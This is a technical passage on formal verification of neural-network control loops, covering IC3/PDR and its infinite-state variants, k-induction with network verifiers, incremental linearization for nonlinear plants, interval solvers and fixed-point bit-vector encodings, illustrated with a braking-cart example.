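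Aaron Bradley introduced IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), in 2011. It builds an invariant piece by piece, and each solver query contains only one copy of Next.

IC3/PDR maintains a list of sets of states F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, called frames. Frame Fᵢ contains every state that the system can reach in at most i steps, and usually many others. F₀ is Init, each frame contains the previous one, and every step from Fᵢ ends in Fᵢ₊₁. All frames except possibly the last exclude the unsafe states. The algorithm represents each frame as a list of clauses, each of which excludes some states.

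1. Look for an unsafe state s in the last frame, Fₖ. If there is none, go to 5.
2. Check whether any state in the frame before, other than s itself, has s as a successor. The query is Fₖ₋₁ ∧ ¬s ∧ Next ∧ s'.
3. If the solver finds a predecessor, make it the new target and repeat the check one frame earlier. If the chain of predecessors arrives at F₀, it is a run from an initial state to an unsafe one, and the algorithm reports it.
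4. If the solver finds no predecessor, block the target. First enlarge it to a set of states that passes the same check (generalising), then add a clause to this frame and all earlier ones after F₀ that excludes the whole set. Return to the target that led here, or to 1.
5. Add a new last frame that contains all states. Then push clauses forward: if a clause of Fᵢ still holds after every step from Fᵢ, add it to Fᵢ₊₁.
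6. If two neighbouring frames now agree, stop. No step leads out of them, they contain Init, and they exclude the unsafe states, so they are an inductive invariant. Otherwise go back to 1.

The algorithm is fast on hardware because it generalises. In a circuit with 20 memory bits, a state is a list of 20 values. If the check in step 2 still succeeds when the target specifies only five of them, a single clause excludes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 states.

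### Blocking regions instead of points

Over the reals, a state is a point such as x = 0.9, y = 0.3. Dropping one of the two equations turns the point into a line, but infinitely many lines remain. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues warn in *Infinite-state Invariant Checking with IC3 and Predicate Abstraction* that applying the hardware algorithm directly would exclude one point at a time and would probably never finish blocking. A version for real numbers therefore has to block whole regions.

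Quantifier elimination is one way to find the states from which the cart hits the wall in the next step. These are the states (x, y) for which some x' and y' satisfy Next with x' ≥ 1, and eliminating x' and y' reduces this condition to x + y ≥ 1. Cimatti and Griggio, who generalised IC3 from SAT to SMT in *Software Model Checking via IC3*, compute their targets this way. Because full elimination can be slow, they compute only part of the predecessor region. Choosing the part around the point the solver has found is called model-based projection.

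The braking example produces an endless list if we use exact regions. We get each row below from the previous one by replacing x with x + y and y with y/2, as one step does when the speed is positive.

| Steps to the wall | Region to block (y > 0) | Left side for the initial state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x ≥ 1 | 0 |
| 1 | x + y ≥ 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | x + 1.5y ≥ 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | x + 1.75y ≥ 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | x + 1.875y ≥ 1 | 0.9375 |

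The last column stays below 1, so the initial state lies outside every region and the algorithm can block them all. But each region is larger than the one before. Once Fₖ excludes the wall, frame Fᵢ excludes the regions for 0 to k − i steps, one more region than Fᵢ₊₁ excludes. No two frames are ever equal, so the algorithm never terminates.

This is also why k-induction failed. The states outside the first k regions are those from which the cart stays clear of the wall for another k − 1 steps, and for every k, some of these states reach the wall in exactly k steps.

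The coefficients 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 approach 2, so a person who sees them will try x + 2y ≤ 1, the inequality from the invariant we already know. This inequality also works with y > 0 in place of x < 1, because halving keeps the speed positive and x ≤ 1 − 2y < 1. The only ReLU is active throughout this set, so the network's second case never applies. Projection can't find this invariant, though, because it computes predecessor regions one at a time and never their limit.

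Craig interpolation can enlarge the region that the algorithm blocks. If two formulas A and C contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula J that follows from A, contradicts C and contains only variables that occur in both. If A describes the states that the cart can reach in at most one step and C describes the region to block, J contains all of those states and none of the region, so the algorithm may exclude everything outside J.

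In the braking example, the cart can reach (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) in at most one step. Let C be the region x < 1 and x + y ≥ 1. The inequalities x + y ≤ 0.75 and x + 2y ≤ 1 each separate the two points from C. If the solver returns x + y ≤ 0.75, the next state, (0.75, 0.125), violates the new clause because 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, and the search continues. If it returns x + 2y ≤ 1, the clause holds after every later step and the proof is complete. Both inequalities are correct interpolants, so whether the solver returns the useful one depends on how it refuted the query.

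Cimatti and colleagues describe another way to enlarge a blocked region, by relaxing an inequality t ≤ c to t ≤ c + c' for some positive c' while the check still succeeds. This alone would not help with the cart, because it moves a boundary without changing its slope, so it cannot turn x + 1.75y into x + 2y. Better heuristics would help on many systems, but none can always succeed. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that reachability is undecidable for loops with ReLU controllers even when the plant is trivial.

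### Predicate abstraction: IC3ia

*IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2013) avoids the problem of infinitely many points by describing states only by a finite list of predicates, yes-or-no conditions such as x < 1. An abstract state records which predicates hold, and one abstract state can follow another if at least one concrete step connects them. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, so the hardware version of IC3 works almost unchanged.

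Listing all the abstract steps in advance often becomes impractical with a few dozen predicates. The new algorithm, now usually called IC3ia, leaves the list implicit. To check whether a clause c survives a step from a frame F, it gives the solver the formula

F(s) ∧ c(s) ∧ s ~ t ∧ Next(t, t') ∧ t' ~ s' ∧ ¬c(s'),

where s ~ t means that s and t agree on every predicate. The step may start at any state t that looks the same as s and end at any t' that looks the same as s'. The solver thereby searches for an abstract step without a table of them.

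For the braking example, Init and the safety property supply the predicates x = 0, y = 0.5 and x < 1. After one step the first two are false and x < 1 is true. A cart at 0.9 with speed 0.2 gives the predicates the same truth values, and its next position is 1.1. IC3ia therefore finds an abstract run that hits the wall in two steps. It then uses the exact formulas to check whether a real run follows this path. After one step the real cart is at 0.5 with speed 0.25 and can't reach the wall in the next step, so the abstract run is spurious. An interpolant from the failed check provides a new predicate, and IC3ia resumes the search with all the clauses it had already found.

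If the new predicate is x + 2y ≤ 1, the next round completes the proof. If it is x + y ≤ 0.75, a spurious three-step run appears and IC3ia must refine again. Abstraction makes every round finite, but the number of rounds still depends on the interpolants. Even an easy system can need several rounds. In an example from Cimatti and colleagues, one integer counter grows by 1 at each step and another grows by the value of the first, and the proof takes eight rounds and four refinements.

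The method's main advantage is that it needs no quantifier elimination, only a way to discover new predicates. It therefore also works for integers and bit-vectors. In several of the 2013 benchmarks, the search introduced hundreds of predicates and still finished. The model checker nuXmv uses this algorithm.

### Property-directed k-induction in Sally

Sally is an SMT-based model checker from SRI International. Dutertre and colleagues first gave it a version of IC3 for infinite-state systems, but on hard examples the search accumulated so many auxiliary facts that it ran slowly and used too much memory. They then replaced IC3's one-step induction with k-induction. The resulting algorithm, PD-KIND, finds shorter invariants and has cut some verification times from minutes to seconds.

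PD-KIND maintains a single set of formulas that hold in all states reachable within n steps. At first n is 0 and the set contains only the safety property. Each formula is paired with a region that it excludes and from which the system could reach an unsafe state. In each round the algorithm picks a k of at most n + 1 and checks whether each formula must hold in the next state after k consecutive states that satisfy the whole set. If every formula passes, the set is a k-inductive proof of safety.

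When a formula fails, PD-KIND first looks for a sequence of k steps that ends in the excluded region. If it finds one, it projects the sequence back to a region of starting states and checks whether the system can reach that region from Init. If it can, the property is false. If it can't, an interpolant becomes a new formula that excludes the starting region.

If no sequence ends in the excluded region, PD-KIND checks whether the system can reach the start of the sequence that made the induction test fail. If it can, the formula is too strong, and PD-KIND replaces it with the statement that the state lies outside the excluded region. Otherwise, PD-KIND strengthens the set with an interpolant. These reachability checks go backwards one step at a time, as in IC3, so only the induction tests contain several copies of Next.

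PD-KIND terminates on every property that is k-inductive for some k, provided that it keeps trying larger values of k and that the interpolation procedure can return only finitely many answers to a fixed query. Most interpolation procedures don't ensure the second condition, as Dutertre and colleagues admit. Some variants of IC3 may run forever even on an inductive property. The guarantee doesn't cover the braking example, because x < 1 is not k-inductive for any k, so Sally too depends on the interpolation procedure happening to return a suitable interpolant.

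In 2016 Jovanović and Dutertre compared the tools on 1,068 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. PD-KIND solved 987, nuXmv 973, the PDR engine Spacer 965 and an older PDR engine in Z3 948. With k fixed at 1, PD-KIND solved 979, so longer induction steps gained only 11 proofs and lost 3 counterexamples. A set named after Lustre, a programming language for embedded control software, supplied 790 of the problems. Dutertre and colleagues advise keeping k small when the transition formula is complex, because every additional step adds another copy of it to the query. This advice is particularly relevant when the formula contains a neural network.

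### A network inside the transition formula

Each IC3 query has the form F ∧ c ∧ Next ∧ ¬c'. When Next contains a ReLU controller and a linear plant, the query is satisfiable if the network's command drives the plant out of region c from some state in F ∧ c. If we treat the plant's equations as one more layer, this is a neural network verification problem of the kind α,β-CROWN solves. IC3 solves such a query for every target, every attempt to generalise a block and every clause it tries to push.

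Model checkers pass these queries to general SMT solvers. Sally, for example, uses Yices 2 for projection and MathSAT 5 for interpolation. Earlier versions of both solvers did poorly in the Reluplex comparison, even though each query there concerned a single evaluation of a network. Replacing them with a fast network verifier is not straightforward, because verifiers typically return a verdict and perhaps a counterexample, while IC3 also needs regions and interpolants.

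Each of those regions lies within a single activation pattern of the network. When the solver finds a predecessor, the values at that point determine which units are active. With that pattern fixed, every internal value is a linear function of the state, so projection is simple substitution. The resulting region has one inequality per unit, which keeps the unit active or inactive as it was at that point, and a few more for the target. For the controller with two layers of 64 units, that makes about 130 inequalities. The next query may return a point just outside the region, where a different pattern applies. By the earlier estimate, that network has up to 4.6 × 10¹¹ patterns. Most of them will be irrelevant to any given target, but the algorithm does not limit how many it must go through.

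The effect is visible with one neuron. The exact predecessor region of x + y ≥ 1 is

(y ≥ 0 ∧ x + 1.5y ≥ 1) ∨ (y < 0 ∧ x + 2y ≥ 1).

The part with y < 0 contains only states beyond the wall and is of no interest, but the solver has to establish that.

Interpolants have a similar problem. To prove that no step from a frame ends in the target, the solver splits on the ReLUs and refutes each branch by arithmetic. The interpolant combines a piece from every branch, so a proof with thousands of branches can yield a formula of comparable size. Adding it to a frame makes all later queries harder. IC3ia does somewhat better because it takes only the individual inequalities from the interpolant as predicates, but a large interpolant can still supply an unmanageable number of them. The invariant we want may be far simpler than these formulas, as in the braking example, where x + 2y ≤ 1 does not distinguish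 between the network's two cases.

There seem to be hardly any published runs of nuXmv, Sally, Spacer or the comparable model checkers Kind 2 and Pono on a closed loop with a trained network. It is therefore largely unknown whether they could handle a controller with 20 or 50 units. The 2016 comparison doesn't answer this, because most of its problems came from the Lustre set. Testing it would be easy, since all the formulas fit the tools' input languages.

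Researchers have tended to avoid this difficulty. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) approximates a trained network by a short program and computes an inductive invariant for the program. In one example, the network has hidden layers of 240 and 200 units, and the program has three conditional branches. The verified program then monitors the network and takes over when the network is about to leave the safe region. In 1,000 simulated runs, the network alone caused 60 unsafe cases. With the program in place there were none, and the program intervened 65 times. The invariant holds only for the program, so it does not show whether the network is safe on its own.

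*Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (2023) compares PLCverif, a verification tool for industrial controller code, with the network verifier nnenum and with Z3 on a neural controller for the cooling towers of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The comparison covers the controller's own behaviour but not the closed loop.

### k-induction on learned controllers

k-induction needs only a verdict and a counterexample from its solver, so a network verifier can take the solver's place. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with whiRL 2.0, a tool that writes k copies of the network into one query and passes it to Marabou, a verifier from the group behind Reluplex. whiRL 2.0 alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, and increases k when neither gives an answer.

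Amir and colleagues' main example is Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten time steps, and its one hidden layer has 48 ReLUs. They proved two liveness properties, which state that something desirable eventually happens. Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions remain excellent, and eventually lowers it if they remain poor in a particular way.

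To prove such a property, the tool searches for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which the desired event fails to occur:

Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Good(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬Good(sₖ).

If no such sequence exists, the event occurs at least once in every k steps, and no base case is necessary. For raising the rate, k = 2 was enough, and the proof took a few seconds on a query with 96 ReLUs. For lowering it, the proof required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours on a query with 240 ReLUs. The two properties differ, so the times don't isolate the effect of k, but Amir and colleagues note that copying the network can make the running time grow exponentially.

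Aurora's consecutive inputs overlap in nine of their ten time steps, which keeps the copies manageable because five copies of the network have 42 independent inputs between them instead of 150. The loop is hardly closed, though, since the transition formula, as Amir and colleagues describe it, requires only that the inputs overlap and lets the new statistics take any values within the range that the property assumes. The proof is therefore robust, because it doesn't depend on a model of the internet, but it also avoids the hard part of the braking example, where safety depends on how the effects of many commands add up.

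The same tool proved the safety property that Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of streamed video, does not pick the highest resolution when downloads are slow and the buffer is short. The proof took about 20 minutes at k = 1 and assumed that every four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. With k = 1, the result is in effect about single decisions, much like the open-loop properties of ACAS Xu.

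*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) studies spacecraft docking, which is closer to the loops considered here. A network steers one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. The state consists of two positions and two velocities, and for a fixed control period the equations of motion are linear in the state and the thrust. The goal is to prove that the spacecraft eventually docks. Because its distance to the target may grow for a while, the paper checks the weaker statement that after some number k of steps, either the distance or the speed has decreased by at least a fixed amount. It measures both as sums of absolute values, which keeps the query piecewise linear.

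The original controller, which had two hidden layers of 256 units, failed verification. The process was slow, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every k the team tried. In one counterexample, the craft starts about 0.7 metres from the target, moves steadily away and turns round only after many steps. The team then retrained the controller to make it easier to verify. They reduced each hidden layer to 20 units, replaced tanh with ReLU, removed two inputs and changed the reward so that the craft would head for the target more directly.

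The new controller passed checks covering positions up to 25 metres from the target and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis. Mandal and colleagues divided this space into 25 regions and subdivided those that took too long, ending with 71. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3, so the largest query contained 12 copies of the network, with 480 ReLUs in total. Half of the regions took less than two seconds, and the slowest took 4,296 seconds. Regions near the target were the hardest.

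The result shows that the craft can't drift away forever, since its speed can't keep falling without end, but it doesn't show that the craft arrives. That would also require proving that a craft which has started to approach keeps getting closer, which Mandal and colleagues leave to future work. The argument also applies the k-step check repeatedly along a run, so it needs the craft to stay within the region that the checks covered. Staying there is itself a safety property over unlimited time, and the 71 checks do not establish it.

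For the actual safety requirement, a speed limit that tightens near the target, the team used a trained certificate. A second network V assigns every state a number that is at most β for initial states and at least some larger value α for unsafe ones. As long as V is at most β and the craft has not docked, each step must lower V by a fixed amount. The craft therefore stays in the set of states with V ≤ β until it docks, and it must dock eventually because V has a lower bound. Marabou checks these conditions one step at a time, with one copy of the controller and two of V in the query. Mandal and colleagues describe the certificates, which cover both docking and the speed limit, as their most complete verification results.

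## Nonlinear plants and smooth activation functions

The docking spacecraft has linear equations of motion, but air drag and turning make the equations for most vehicles nonlinear. IC3/PDR depends on operations that are fast for linear formulas and very slow for polynomials. One workaround is to keep IC3's formulas linear and add facts about multiplication only when a proof needs them.

### What IC3/PDR lacks for polynomials

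Suppose air drag also slows the braking cart, so that

x' = x + y, y' = y − 0.5·ReLU(y) − 0.1·y².

With drag, the cart loses speed slightly faster than before and is still safe. IC3/PDR works backward from the wall. For positive speeds, the region that leads to a collision in one step is x + y ≥ 1, and the region for two steps is x + 1.5y − 0.1y² ≥ 1. These regions all had straight edges without drag, but now each further step back substitutes a quadratic for y and doubles the polynomial's degree, which reaches 1,024 at eleven steps.

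Substitution works here because each state has exactly one successor. If the model includes unpredictable inputs, such as wind or another driver's actions, a state can have several successors, and the solver has to eliminate variables from polynomial inequalities. The standard method for this, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

IC3 also needs interpolants. According to *Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018), no solver could compute them for nonlinear real arithmetic (NRA) in 2018. *Interpolation and Model Checking for Nonlinear Arithmetic* (Jovanović and Dutertre, 2021) presented the first complete procedure for computing them. To separate a formula A from a formula C, one solver finds a point that satisfies C, and another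 checks whether A allows it. If A doesn't, the second solver returns a formula that follows from A and excludes the point. The solvers repeat this until the returned formulas exclude every point that satisfies C.

The returned formula must exclude more than the one point. If A is y = x² and C is y < 0, the first point might be y = −1. The reply "y ≠ −1" would be correct but would leave infinitely many negative numbers, whereas "y ≥ 0" excludes them all. To guarantee that the exchange ends, Jovanović and Dutertre require a solver that can't produce an endless sequence of such replies. They built the procedure into a model checker that searches for k-inductive invariants and report that it works very well on industrial benchmarks.

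Speed remains a problem because IC3 sends its solver a large number of small queries, many of them satisfiable, and relies on fast answers. Complete solvers for nonlinear real arithmetic (NRA) mostly use some form of cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which can take a very long time on a single query.

k-induction is easier to carry over because it needs only verdicts from the solver, but it often fails. Cimatti and colleagues give an example with three variables. Initially x and y are at least 2 and z = x·y. Each step adds 1 to both x and y and sets z to their new product. The property z ≥ x + y holds in every reachable state, but it isn't k-inductive for any k. For k = 3, the solver can start at x = y = −2 with z = 4. The next two states, (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), also satisfy the property, and then (1, 1, 1) violates it. For a larger k, it starts further back, at x = y = 1 − k.

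### Incremental linearization

Cimatti and colleagues simplify the system rather than change IC3. Their method, incremental linearization, is part of the model checker nuXmv.

1. Replace every product x·y of two variables with f(x, y), where f is an uninterpreted function. The only rule for such a function is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Everything else in the formula is linear.
2. Run IC3ia on this abstraction. If it finds an invariant, the original system is safe too, because multiplication is one of the functions that f may stand for.
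3. If IC3ia finds an unsafe run instead, write out as many copies of Next as the run has steps and search for a run of that length with correct products. A linear solver proposes values, and whenever a value of f differs from the true product, the method adds a linear constraint that rules it out.
4. If the search finds a run with correct products, report it as a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, add the constraints that this proof used to Init and Next, and return to 2.

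For the cart with drag, the abstraction contains f(y, y) in place of y². Nothing yet prevents f(0.5, 0.5) from being −10, in which case the drag accelerates the cart to a speed of 1.25 and it hits the wall in the second step. The true square is 0.25. The method therefore adds the rule that a product is positive if both factors have the same sign, and zero if one of them is zero. With f(y, y) ≥ 0, the old invariant "x < 1 and x + 2y ≤ 1" works again, because for y ≥ 0

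x' + 2y' = x + 2y − 0.2·f(y, y) ≤ x + 2y.

This proof doesn't depend on how strong the drag is. IC3ia still has to find the inequality x + 2y ≤ 1, and whether it does depends on the interpolants, as before.

### One refinement in numbers

Sign constraints alone are often too weak. In another example from Cimatti and colleagues, a formula contains two products, and the linear solver returns f(2, 3) = 7 and f(3, −4) = 5. The second value has the wrong sign. The pair also violates monotonicity, because 2 and 3 are no larger in absolute value than 3 and −4, respectively, so the first product can't be larger in absolute value than the second, but 7 is larger than 5.

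These two rules still allow f(2, 3) = 7 if the other product becomes −12. To exclude it, the method uses the plane that touches the surface u·w at the point (2, 3), which is 3u + 2w − 6. The difference between the surface and the plane is

u·w − (3u + 2w − 6) = (u − 2)(w − 3).

The right-hand side is zero if u = 2 or w = 3, so the method adds the constraints f(2, w) = 2w and f(u, 3) = 3u, which force f(2, 3) to be 6. If u − 2 and w − 3 have the same sign, the product lies above the tangent plane. If they have opposite signs, it lies below. All these constraints are linear and hold in every run, not just the one that prompted them.

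The plane is accurate near its point of contact and poor elsewhere. At (2.5, 3.5) it gives 8.5 for a product of 8.75, but at (4, 5) it gives 16 for a product of 20. It also bounds the product from only one side in each region, so the loop could keep improving a lower bound forever when the proof needs an upper one. nuXmv therefore adds more planes, here at (2, 0) and (0, 3). In the box with u between 0 and 2 and w between 0 and 3, the planes together now bound the product from both sides. These bounds are still loose. At the centre, where the product is 1.5, f may take any value between 0 and 3.

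The tangent plane at (2, 2) lets the second run of IC3ia prove the property in the example on which k-induction fails. If x and y are both above 2, the plane gives z > 2x + 2y − 4, which is at least x + y because x + y is at least 4. If x = 2, it gives z = 2y, which is at least 2 + y, and the same argument works for y = 2.

For a square, the same planes give the bounds that OVERT uses. For example, the planes at (5, 5) and (0, 10) reproduce OVERT's two lines for air drag at speeds between 0 and 10. OVERT chooses its pieces before the search starts, while incremental linearization adds a piece where a spurious run shows that one is needed.

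The method needs an invariant with flat faces, or one that we can justify with a few planes, and some systems have neither. Jovanović and Dutertre describe a system with three running sums. At each step, the system adds x·y to S₁, x² to S₂ and y² to S₃, for arbitrary x and y. The property S₁² ≤ S₂·S₃ is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it becomes inductive once we add S₂ ≥ 0 and S₃ ≥ 0. The reachable states fill this curved cone, so no finite set of linear inequalities on the three sums can replace it.

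### Exponentials, sines and smooth units

Cimatti and colleagues treat the exponential and the sine as uninterpreted functions too. Checking a proposed value is harder, because values such as e² are irrational and the solver calculates with fractions. The solver therefore computes two Taylor polynomials, one below the function and one above, and adds terms until they are close enough at the point being checked.

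Suppose the solver proposes e² = 3, when the true value is about 7.389. The exponential curves upward, so its tangents lie below it. The exact tangent at 2 has irrational coefficients, but the tangent to the lower Taylor polynomial has rational ones, and it gives the constraint

f(x) > 155/21 + (331/45)·(x − 2).

At x = 2 the right-hand side is about 7.381, so the value cannot be 3. Ruling out a proposed value that is too high, such as 10, requires a straight line between two points above the curve, and this bound holds only between those points.

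The sine needs more care because its curvature changes sign. The method shifts every argument into the range from −π to π and refines the function only there. It represents π as a variable between 333/106 and 355/113 and narrows these bounds if necessary.

MathSAT, the solver underneath nuXmv, rewrites other functions in terms of these two. For example, it rewrites l = log x as e^l = x. Cimatti and colleagues don't mention sigmoid or tanh, but the same method works for them. A sigmoid unit with input z and output r can be encoded as r·E + r = E, where E = eᶻ, and a tanh unit as r·E + r = E − 1, where E = e²ᶻ. Each smooth unit adds one exponential and one product to the formula, and the solver has to approximate both.

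It would probably be better to bound the activation function directly. Tanh curves upward below zero and downward above it, so tangents and chords apply to it without the detour through E. The earlier piecewise-linear enclosure of tanh allowed outputs 0.13 too high at z = 0.794. If a spurious run used that gap, the constraint

r ≤ 0.661 + 0.564·(z − 0.794) for z ≥ 0

would close it almost completely at that point. The enclosure would stay as coarse as before in places that no spurious run has used.

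The solver can sometimes confirm a counterexample even if its exact values are irrational. It fixes the other variables and checks that the formula holds for every value the function could take within its computed bounds. But for x·x = 2, whose only solutions are irrational, the solver tries one fraction after another and never stops.

### The published evaluation

Cimatti and colleagues tested the method on 114 transition systems with polynomials and 126 with exponentials or trigonometric functions. Each run had one hour and 6 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many systems each method proved safe and how many it proved unsafe.

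| Method | Polynomial (114), safe / unsafe | Transcendental (126), safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental linearization in nuXmv | 65 / 16 | 61 / 26 |
| Interpolation in iSAT3 | 48 / 2 | 21 / 27 |
| k-induction with Z3 | 22 / 25 | not applicable |
| Linear abstraction without refinement | 37 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| k-induction with MathSAT | 20 / 13 | 8 / 21 |
| Bounded model checking with Z3 | 0 / 26 | not applicable |
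| k-induction with dReal | 16 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

iSAT3 needs bounded variables, so its transcendental results come from versions of the systems with all real variables between −300 and 300. On these, incremental linearization proved 61 safe and 25 unsafe.

The refinement loop raises the number of polynomial systems proved safe from 37 to 65. Without it, the abstraction uses only a few fixed rules, such as the signs of products. An exact solver is better at finding bugs. Z3 found 26 unsafe polynomial systems, compared with 16 for incremental linearization.

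Most of the polynomial systems (65) come from a collection of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. A translator replaced their continuous time with sampling at a fixed rate. nuXmv settled 41 of these, but the results apply to the sampled approximations and may not hold for the original systems. The other polynomial systems include handwritten examples, C programs and two models of a transport aircraft whose equations are mostly linear. The transcendental systems are almost all discretised hybrid systems. Irfan's (2018) thesis of the same title also connects nuXmv to Simulink, a design tool in which control engineers often build plant models.

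Cimatti and colleagues describe none of these systems as containing a neural network. The results show that the method can cope with nonlinear plants, but they provide little evidence about a plant and a trained controller together. A ReLU controller would add many case distinctions but no products of variables, since its weights are constants. In the cruise control benchmark, the only product to abstract would then be the square of the speed. A sigmoid or tanh controller would add an exponential and a product for every unit.

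### Interval solvers and delta-decidability

dReal, the solver that was slower than OVERT on the pendulum, calculates with intervals, as iSAT3 does. It answers either "unsatisfiable" or "δ-satisfiable", which means that a weakened version of the formula has a solution. Here δ is a small tolerance that the user chooses. In the definition that Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026), in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, give, the weakening replaces t = 0 with −δ ≤ t ≤ δ and t < 0 with t < δ.

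If every variable has a bounded range, an algorithm can always reach one of these answers, even for formulas with sines and exponentials. This property, called delta-decidability, is possible because the answers overlap. If a formula has no solution but its weakened version does, the solver may return either answer.

A safety proof relies only on "unsatisfiable" answers, which are exact. A "δ-satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm. In the original braking example, the cart is 1/1024 short of the wall after ten steps. With δ = 0.001, x ≥ 0.999 counts as a collision in the weakened formula, so the solver may report one. The tolerance also applies to every equation in every step. These small errors add up, so a false alarm is possible as early as step 6, and a smaller δ delays it but does not prevent it.

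An inductive proof has the same difficulty if the invariant has no margin. For positive speeds the cart keeps x + 2y constant, so a state with x + 2y = 1 stays on the edge of the invariant. To check that no step leaves the set, the solver searches for a successor with x' + 2y' > 1. The weakened condition is x' + 2y' > 1 − δ, which the successor of this edge state satisfies for every positive δ. dReal can therefore return "δ-satisfiable" at any precision, even though the invariant is correct. An interval solver needs an invariant for which every step ends inside the set by some margin. Lyapunov functions lose this margin near the target because they decrease less and less there, which is one reason to exclude a small ball around the target from the check.

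False alarms are common. Cimatti and colleagues tested dReal and MathSAT on 11,354 single polynomial formulas, of which dReal proved 4,239 unsatisfiable and MathSAT 5,338. On 583 formulas that have no solution, dReal answered "maybe satisfiable" whatever the precision. In bounded model checking of the 114 polynomial systems, dReal reported 39 possible violations and couldn't confirm any of them.

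### Newer solvers and the limits of size

In June 2026, Gallego-Hernández and colleagues presented a solver that combines several of these ideas. It extends Yices2 and abstracts only the sine and the exponential, while an exact method handles the products. If a proposed solution conflicts with the true value of a sine or exponential, the solver adds a polynomial constraint derived from Taylor series or from quotients of polynomials. The user can fix a tolerance and accept "δ-satisfiable" as an answer. Alternatively, the solver lowers the tolerance whenever it can't decide and keeps the constraints it has already learned.

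The prototype outperformed MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal on both the satisfiable and the unsatisfiable instances among 2,512 formulas that Cimatti and colleagues had collected. The test used single formulas, so it doesn't show how the solver would perform inside IC3. Yices2 and the interpolation procedure of Jovanović and Dutertre both use the MCSAT architecture, and the procedure works in principle for any theory MCSAT supports. Combining them may therefore be possible, although termination would no longer be certain. Work on the linear abstraction also continues, for example in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2026).

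Each approach has its own limit as the system grows. Exact polynomial solving is limited by the number of variables. If the computation required grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n variables, this figure is 65,536 for four variables and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. This is a worst case, but encoding a network with one variable per unit adds hundreds of variables to the formula.

The main limit on interval solvers is the number of dimensions they have to split. Dividing each of four state variables into 20 parts gives 160,000 boxes, and doing the same with six variables gives 64 million. The intervals also widen from layer to layer, so a larger network needs smaller initial boxes.

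Incremental linearization can require a large number of planes. Bounding one product to within 0.01 for factors between −10 and 10 takes a grid of about 100 by 100 cells. The method is meant to need only a few of these cells, but there is no limit on how many spurious counterexamples it must rule out. Cimatti and colleagues found that many more runs exhausted their memory on transcendental systems than on polynomial ones, and they suspect that the solver was generating useless constraints by brute force.

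The fractions also grow, because a tangent plane at (a, b) contains the number a·b, which can have twice as many digits as its factors. This slows down exact arithmetic. When a fraction gets too long, nuXmv places planes at nearby whole numbers instead. Trained weights make the problem worse, since they already have long denominators when written as fractions.

With a smooth controller, the solver can also spread an error over many units. If the last hidden layer has 64 tanh units with output weights of 1, and the bounds on each unit allow an error of 0.01, the command can be wrong by as much as 0.64. Tightening the bounds on one unit reduces only that unit's share, and the solver can still find a spurious run using the errors in the other 63.

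## Translating the loop to bit-vectors for a hardware model checker

With fixed-width bit-vectors, every quantity takes one of finitely many values, so exponentials, irrational coefficients and ever longer fractions cause no trouble. For example, a tanh unit with a 16-bit input is a table with 65,536 entries. But the engineer must decide how to round every number in the plant and the network, and even a small controller becomes a circuit with millions of gates.

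### Choosing a number format

A fixed-point format has a word length B and F fractional bits, and a stored integer n represents n/2^F. More fractional bits give finer resolution but leave fewer bits for the range. In the cruise control benchmark, a gap of up to 128 metres needs seven bits before the point and one for the sign. With 16-bit words, that leaves eight fractional bits and a resolution of 1/256 metre, about 4 millimetres. Accelerations need less range, so they can have more fractional bits.

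For the network, the translation multiplies every weight and bias by 2^F and rounds the result to a whole number. With F = 4, a weight of 0.3 becomes 5, because 0.3 · 16 = 4.8. The product of two such integers has 2F fractional bits, so the controller divides by 2^F to return to the original format. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, give the rule for a whole unit:

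x = clamp(b + round((w₁·x₁ + … + wₖ·xₖ) / 2^F)).

All the symbols stand for integers. The clamp replaces negative values with 0, as a ReLU does, and values above a fixed cap with the cap.

The model must round exactly as the controller's processor does. Giacobbe and colleagues define their networks with rounding towards zero, but their formula uses an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down. The two results differ by one unit whenever the sum is negative and not a multiple of 2^F.

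Such small differences can determine whether a property holds. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), whose output should be at least 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498), exact arithmetic gives 2.745. With six fractional bits, rounding the inputs down to 47/64 and 31/64 lowers the output to 2.6875, which violates the property. Rounding them to the nearest value instead gives 2.75, which satisfies it.

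The translation must also define what happens on overflow. A sum of k products of B-bit numbers can require 2B + log₂k bits, which is 38 bits for 64 products of 16-bit numbers. If the controller's accumulator is that wide, overflow can't occur inside a layer. If it is narrower, the model must use the same width and wrap or saturate in the same way. In the plant, wrapping is always wrong, because a gap that grows past 128 metres doesn't jump to −128. The model should treat leaving the range as a violation, or use enough bits to make overflow impossible.

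### Rounding the plant

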